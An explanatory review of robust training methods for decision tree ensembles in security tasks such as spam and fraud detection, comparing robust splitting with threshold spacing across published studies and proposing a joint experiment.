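*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* explains the idea with six training points on one feature. An ordinary algorithm puts the threshold between the fourth and fifth points, which separates the two classes perfectly. But an attacker can push both points across it, so accuracy falls from 100% to 66.6% under attack. A threshold between the third and fourth points misclassifies the fourth, but no attack can push any point across it, so accuracy is 83.3% with or without an attack.

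For example, suppose four legitimate emails contain 1, 2, 3 and 8 dollar signs, two spam emails contain 9 and 14, and an attacker can add one dollar sign or remove up to three. With a threshold of 8.5, the attacker can cause two errors by raising the 8 to 9 and lowering the 9 to 6. With a threshold of 4.5, the legitimate email with 8 dollar signs is always misclassified, but the attacker can't cause any more errors because the 3 can only rise to 4 and the 9 can only fall to 6.

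To score a threshold, the algorithm first finds the examples that an attacker could push across it. If s measures how mixed the classes are, the value of the split is

gain = s(before the split) − max s(after the split),

where the maximum covers every way the attacker could distribute the movable examples between the two sides. With 20 movable examples there are about a million ways, and the algorithm has to score every possible threshold on every feature. The published methods differ mainly in how they find or estimate this maximum.

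Robust splitting and spacing can conflict. Suppose legitimate emails have at most 4 dollar signs, spam has at least 12, and the budget is 2. No attack within the budget can move an email across a threshold of 8. Robust splitting can use that threshold in every tree, and the forest then withstands every such attack although its spread is zero. The large-spread condition allows only one tree to split in the safe range between 6 and 10, because thresholds in different trees must be more than 4 apart.

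More generally, if a gap of width w separates the classes, the safe range is w − 2k wide. With that width, the limit on how many trees can use one feature becomes

m < w/(2k).

The other trees have to use different features or accept thresholds within the attacker's reach of some examples.

### Six methods, 2016 to 2021

Kantchelian and colleagues proposed **adversarial boosting** in 2016, before robust splitting. It changes the training data instead of the rule for choosing thresholds. Before training each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to lower the current model's score for the correct class. The new tree then learned from the original and altered images, all with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, the model learned from more than 11 million altered images.

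An exact search would have been too slow, so the program uses a fast approximate attack. This attack targets the whole model built so far, so the method accounts for pixels that mislead several trees at once. But the method doesn't guarantee protection against attacks the program didn't find. The hardened model misclassified 0.20% of the test images, slightly fewer than the original. But it was harder to evade only in L0, so training against one kind of attacker had weakened it against others.

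**Robust decision trees**, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, were the first to account for an attacker when choosing each split. The algorithm estimates the worst case from four possibilities: the attacker moves nothing, pushes all the movable examples to the left, pushes them all to the right, or moves each one to the opposite side. It considers one node at a time. In the boosted version, each tree learns from earlier trees' errors on unaltered examples, so the algorithm doesn't account for a single change that misleads several trees.

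In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) objected that the four cases in that method don't cover everything an attacker might do. They also objected that an attacker can wait until the tree is complete before choosing an attack, so a split that looks safe on its own may not be safe once there are more splits below it. Their method, Treant, minimises the loss on the training data under the worst attack, and passes constraints down the tree to rule out later splits that would invalidate the earlier calculations.

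Treant models an attacker as a set of rules, each with a cost, which the attacker can apply until a budget runs out. One rule might let the attacker add up to 5 to a feature whose value is between 0 and 20, at a cost of 1. On three datasets, against the strongest attacker, Treant forests scored about 10% to 20% higher than earlier defences on the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Treant makes each tree hard to evade individually but doesn't account for how attacks on different trees interact.

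**Provably robust boosting** (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019, *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*) trains the ensemble to reduce its loss under the worst L∞ attack. It calculates this loss exactly for trees with one split. For deeper trees, it adds up the worst score that an attacker could force from each tree. This can overstate the damage, because one change to the input may not produce every tree's worst case, but a model that withstands the combined worst case is certain to withstand the real attack. Each new tree has to improve the combined worst case, so the method considers the ensemble as a whole.

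**Cost-aware ensembles**, published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021, replace the four cases with a greedy search. The algorithm takes the movable examples one at a time and puts each on the side that makes the split worse. Across four datasets, it found a stronger attack than the four cases did for 88% to 99.7% of the splits it scored. It also lets the trainer set a different range for each feature and each direction. Like Chen and colleagues' method, it works node by node and doesn't account for how one change affects several trees.

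**GROOT**, which Vos and Verwer published in 2021, finds the exact worst case for each split, and does so in constant time according to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. It builds each tree separately, so when many trees share a feature, a GROOT forest has only the protection that each tree has on its own.

### How much robust splitting gains and costs

The cost-aware study compared its method with ordinary training and with the method of Chen and colleagues. The table gives the results for boosted trees, where distance means the average L∞ distance to the nearest evasion.

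| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Chen and colleagues | Accuracy, cost-aware | Distance, ordinary | Distance, Chen and colleagues | Distance, cost-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 97.8% | 96.4% | 99.3% | 0.219 | 0.329 | 0.441 |
| RNA sequences | 96.5% | 88.1% | 89.6% | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| Engine misfires | 97.9% | 96.0% | 93.7% | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0.061 | 0.313 | 0.332 |

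On MNIST, both methods made the model more than five times as hard to evade, with little or no loss of accuracy. On the RNA and engine datasets, robustness improved much less and accuracy fell more. The error rate on the RNA data rose from 3.5% to more than 10%. On the engine data, 90.5% of the test examples belong to one class, so an accuracy of 93.7% is only about 3 points better than always predicting that class. The accuracy gain on the tumour data amounts to two of the 137 test cases.

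The comparison between the two robust methods isn't entirely even. On the RNA and engine data, the researchers trained the older method for a budget of 0.2, as Chen and colleagues had done, but chose much smaller budgets of 0.035 and 0.02 for their own cost-aware method. In a comparison on random forests with equal budgets, the cost-aware method's average distance was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of the older method.

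The same researchers then trained models to detect spam links on Twitter, with features scaled from 0 to 1. They rated how much it would cost a spammer to raise or lower each of the 25 features. In one model, the attacker could shift a feature by 0.12 in a direction that cost almost nothing, by 0.06 or 0.03 in more expensive directions, and not at all in the most expensive ones. The average cost of an evasion, weighted by these ratings, rose from 0.010 for the ordinary model to 0.106. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, and the share of harmless links the model flagged rose from 0.9% to 4.1%.

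Training for a stronger attacker didn't always help. When the researchers increased all the ranges in that model by two thirds, the average cost of an evasion dropped to 0.064. The robust models had 150 trees with a maximum depth of 24, compared with 30 trees of depth 8 for the ordinary model, so the new splitting rule may not account for the whole difference between them.

### The 2025 study of training efficiency

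*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compared most of these methods on six datasets. Earlier studies had often chosen their budgets arbitrarily, so the researchers wrote an algorithm to pick one for each dataset. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary random forest and guess a budget.
2. Use an exact solver to find out which test inputs an attacker could flip within that budget.
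3. Calculate the attacker's success rate, 1 − robustness/accuracy.
4. Adjust the budget and repeat until the success rate is about 10%.

They chose a low success rate because large changes are more likely to set off systems that detect attacks. The searches also showed, as mentioned earlier, that deeper forests tend to be easier to evade. On Ionosphere, a small dataset of radar signals, depth made no clear difference, perhaps because shallow trees had already learned all they could.

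Next, the researchers tuned each method for both accuracy and robustness. Each cell in the table gives the median accuracy, then the median robustness.

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Ordinary boosted trees | Provably robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.94 / 0.83 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
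| German credit | 0.06 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| Adult income | 0.0033 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| Malware | 0.007 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Payment fraud | 0.00015 | 0.77 / 0.10 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.03 | 0.78 / 0.78 |

Robust training made a very large difference on payment fraud and a clear one on malware and Ionosphere. On the other three datasets, the tuned ordinary forests were about as robust as the GROOT forests. Class balance may have raised some of the robustness scores, as the researchers suspected for some of the ordinary boosted fraud models.

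The fraud result also shows that a budget can seem mild for one model but be severe for another. The researchers chose the budget so that an attacker would flip about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, but the ordinary forest in the table lost 87% of its correct predictions. They had tuned the two forests separately and don't explain the difference.

The methods differed most in training time. On the fraud data, GROOT took 2.5 seconds and provably robust boosting took 47 minutes. Treant took 48 minutes on Ionosphere, which has only 351 examples, and didn't finish within the 48-hour limit on the three largest datasets.

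The evidence on the method of Chen and colleagues is mixed. The Treant paper reported that models trained with this method were even easier to evade than adversarially boosted ones. In the 2025 study, the method's forests did nearly as well as GROOT, with a robustness of 0.73 on fraud, but its boosted trees barely improved on ordinary ones for malware and Ionosphere. The cost-aware study found a fivefold gain for the boosted version on MNIST. These studies used different attackers, budgets and data, and the ranking of robust methods seems to depend on all three.

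### How the two approaches compare

| | Large-spread condition | Robust splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Make robustness fast to verify | Keep predictions correct under attack |
| Distance it controls | Between thresholds in different trees | Between thresholds and training examples |
| Guarantee | A feature can affect at most one tree within the budget | The split is the best one, or close to it, under the worst local attack |
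| Change in accuracy | Forests: 0 to −10 points; boosted trees: 0 to −3 points | +1 to −8 points in the cost-aware study |
| Verification | Fast for voting forests, and for boosted trees against L∞ attackers | As hard as for ordinary ensembles in general |

Neither guarantee establishes how robust the model will be on new inputs. The large-spread condition can hold even when every threshold lies next to a cluster of training examples. Robust splitting protects the training examples at each split, but test inputs may lie closer to the thresholds, and an attacker may combine weaknesses in several trees. Spacing has its clearest advantage in verification, which both kinds of model need after training.

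In the 2025 study, GROOT forests took about as long to verify as ordinary forests, and verifying them took 10 to 100 times as long as training them. The paper states that nobody had designed a training method for low verification time. This overlooks large-spread ensembles, which were designed for that purpose.

The accuracy figures in the table don't show which approach loses less accuracy, because they come from different datasets and budgets. No published study appears to compare large-spread ensembles with robust splitting on the same data and budgets.

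### Why the published scores can't settle it

The closest match is the MNIST task of telling 2s from 6s, which both groups used for boosted trees.

| | Large-spread study | Cost-aware study |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | about 7,700 | 11,876 |
| Images attacked or verified | about 4,200 | 100 |
| L∞ budget in training | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Largest model allowed or used | 500 trees of up to 256 leaves | 1,000 trees of depth 6 |
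| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.986 |
| Robustness result | 0.97 of images robust at a budget of 0.03 | average distance of 0.332 to the nearest evasion |

The two measures in the last row can't be converted into each other. No evasion on this task needs an L∞ distance of more than 1, because pixel values run from 0 to 1. If p is the share of images with a distance above 0.03, the average can't exceed p + 0.03(1 − p), so an average of 0.332 means only that p is at least 0.31. The true share is probably far higher, because the researchers trained the model to withstand changes ten times as large as 0.03.

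The cost-aware paper also plots accuracy against attack distance, which is closer to what a comparison needs, but the plot uses only 100 test images. With that sample size, an accuracy of 0.97 has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, which is too large to separate two models that both do well at small budgets. The large-spread study has no score to compare at a budget of 0.3.

Both studies also used the Twitter dataset of spam links. The large-spread study tested limits on changes in the model's score, while the cost-aware study measured the average cost of an evasion, so these results can't be compared either.

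Testing both kinds of model at equal budgets would also require changing the large-spread ensembles. The cost-aware study's Twitter tests included an L∞ budget of 0.03. At that budget, at most 17 trees in a large-spread ensemble can split on the same feature, so with 25 features and 150 trees, each tree could use fewer than three features on average. The robustly trained models had no such limit.

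The 2025 study doesn't help here, because it includes no large-spread models and none of its six datasets appears in the large-spread experiments.

### The researchers' aim, and a possible combination

Calzavara and colleagues don't compare their models with robustly trained ones in their experiments, but they can reply that their main aim is efficient verification and that robustness is a by-product. In their paper on boosted trees, they write that they therefore don't consider it a negative result when a large-spread model is slightly less robust than an ordinary one.

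This is a fair description of the design, since the large-spread condition does not refer to the data. An exact score is also useful in itself, because it lets an organisation reject a weak model before deploying it. But the abstract of the 2023 paper by Calzavara and colleagues also presents greater robustness as a benefit, and someone who wants greater robustness still needs to know whether robust splitting would provide more of it.

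The researchers also suggest combining the two approaches, which no published experiment appears to have tested. Their version of LightGBM already skips thresholds that are too close to those in earlier trees. It could score the remaining thresholds by their worst case under attack instead of by how well they separate the unaltered data. Each tree would then avoid thresholds near the training examples whenever the spacing rule left other thresholds available. But both rules need wide gaps in the data, and by the limit m < w/(2k), a gap may have room for thresholds from only a few trees.

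Provably robust boosting looks like a particularly good method to combine with threshold spacing. It adds up each tree's worst score, which may overstate the damage in an ordinary ensemble. The sum is exact in a large-spread ensemble, because an L∞ attacker can achieve every tree's worst case at once. Training would then minimise the true loss under attack instead of an upper bound on it.

An experiment could settle both questions by comparing four models for each dataset and budget: an ordinary ensemble, one with spacing, one with robust splitting and one with both. The researchers would need to tune all four with equal effort and verify them on the same test inputs. If the verifier runs out of time on the two models without spacing, they might have to report ranges for those models instead of exact figures.
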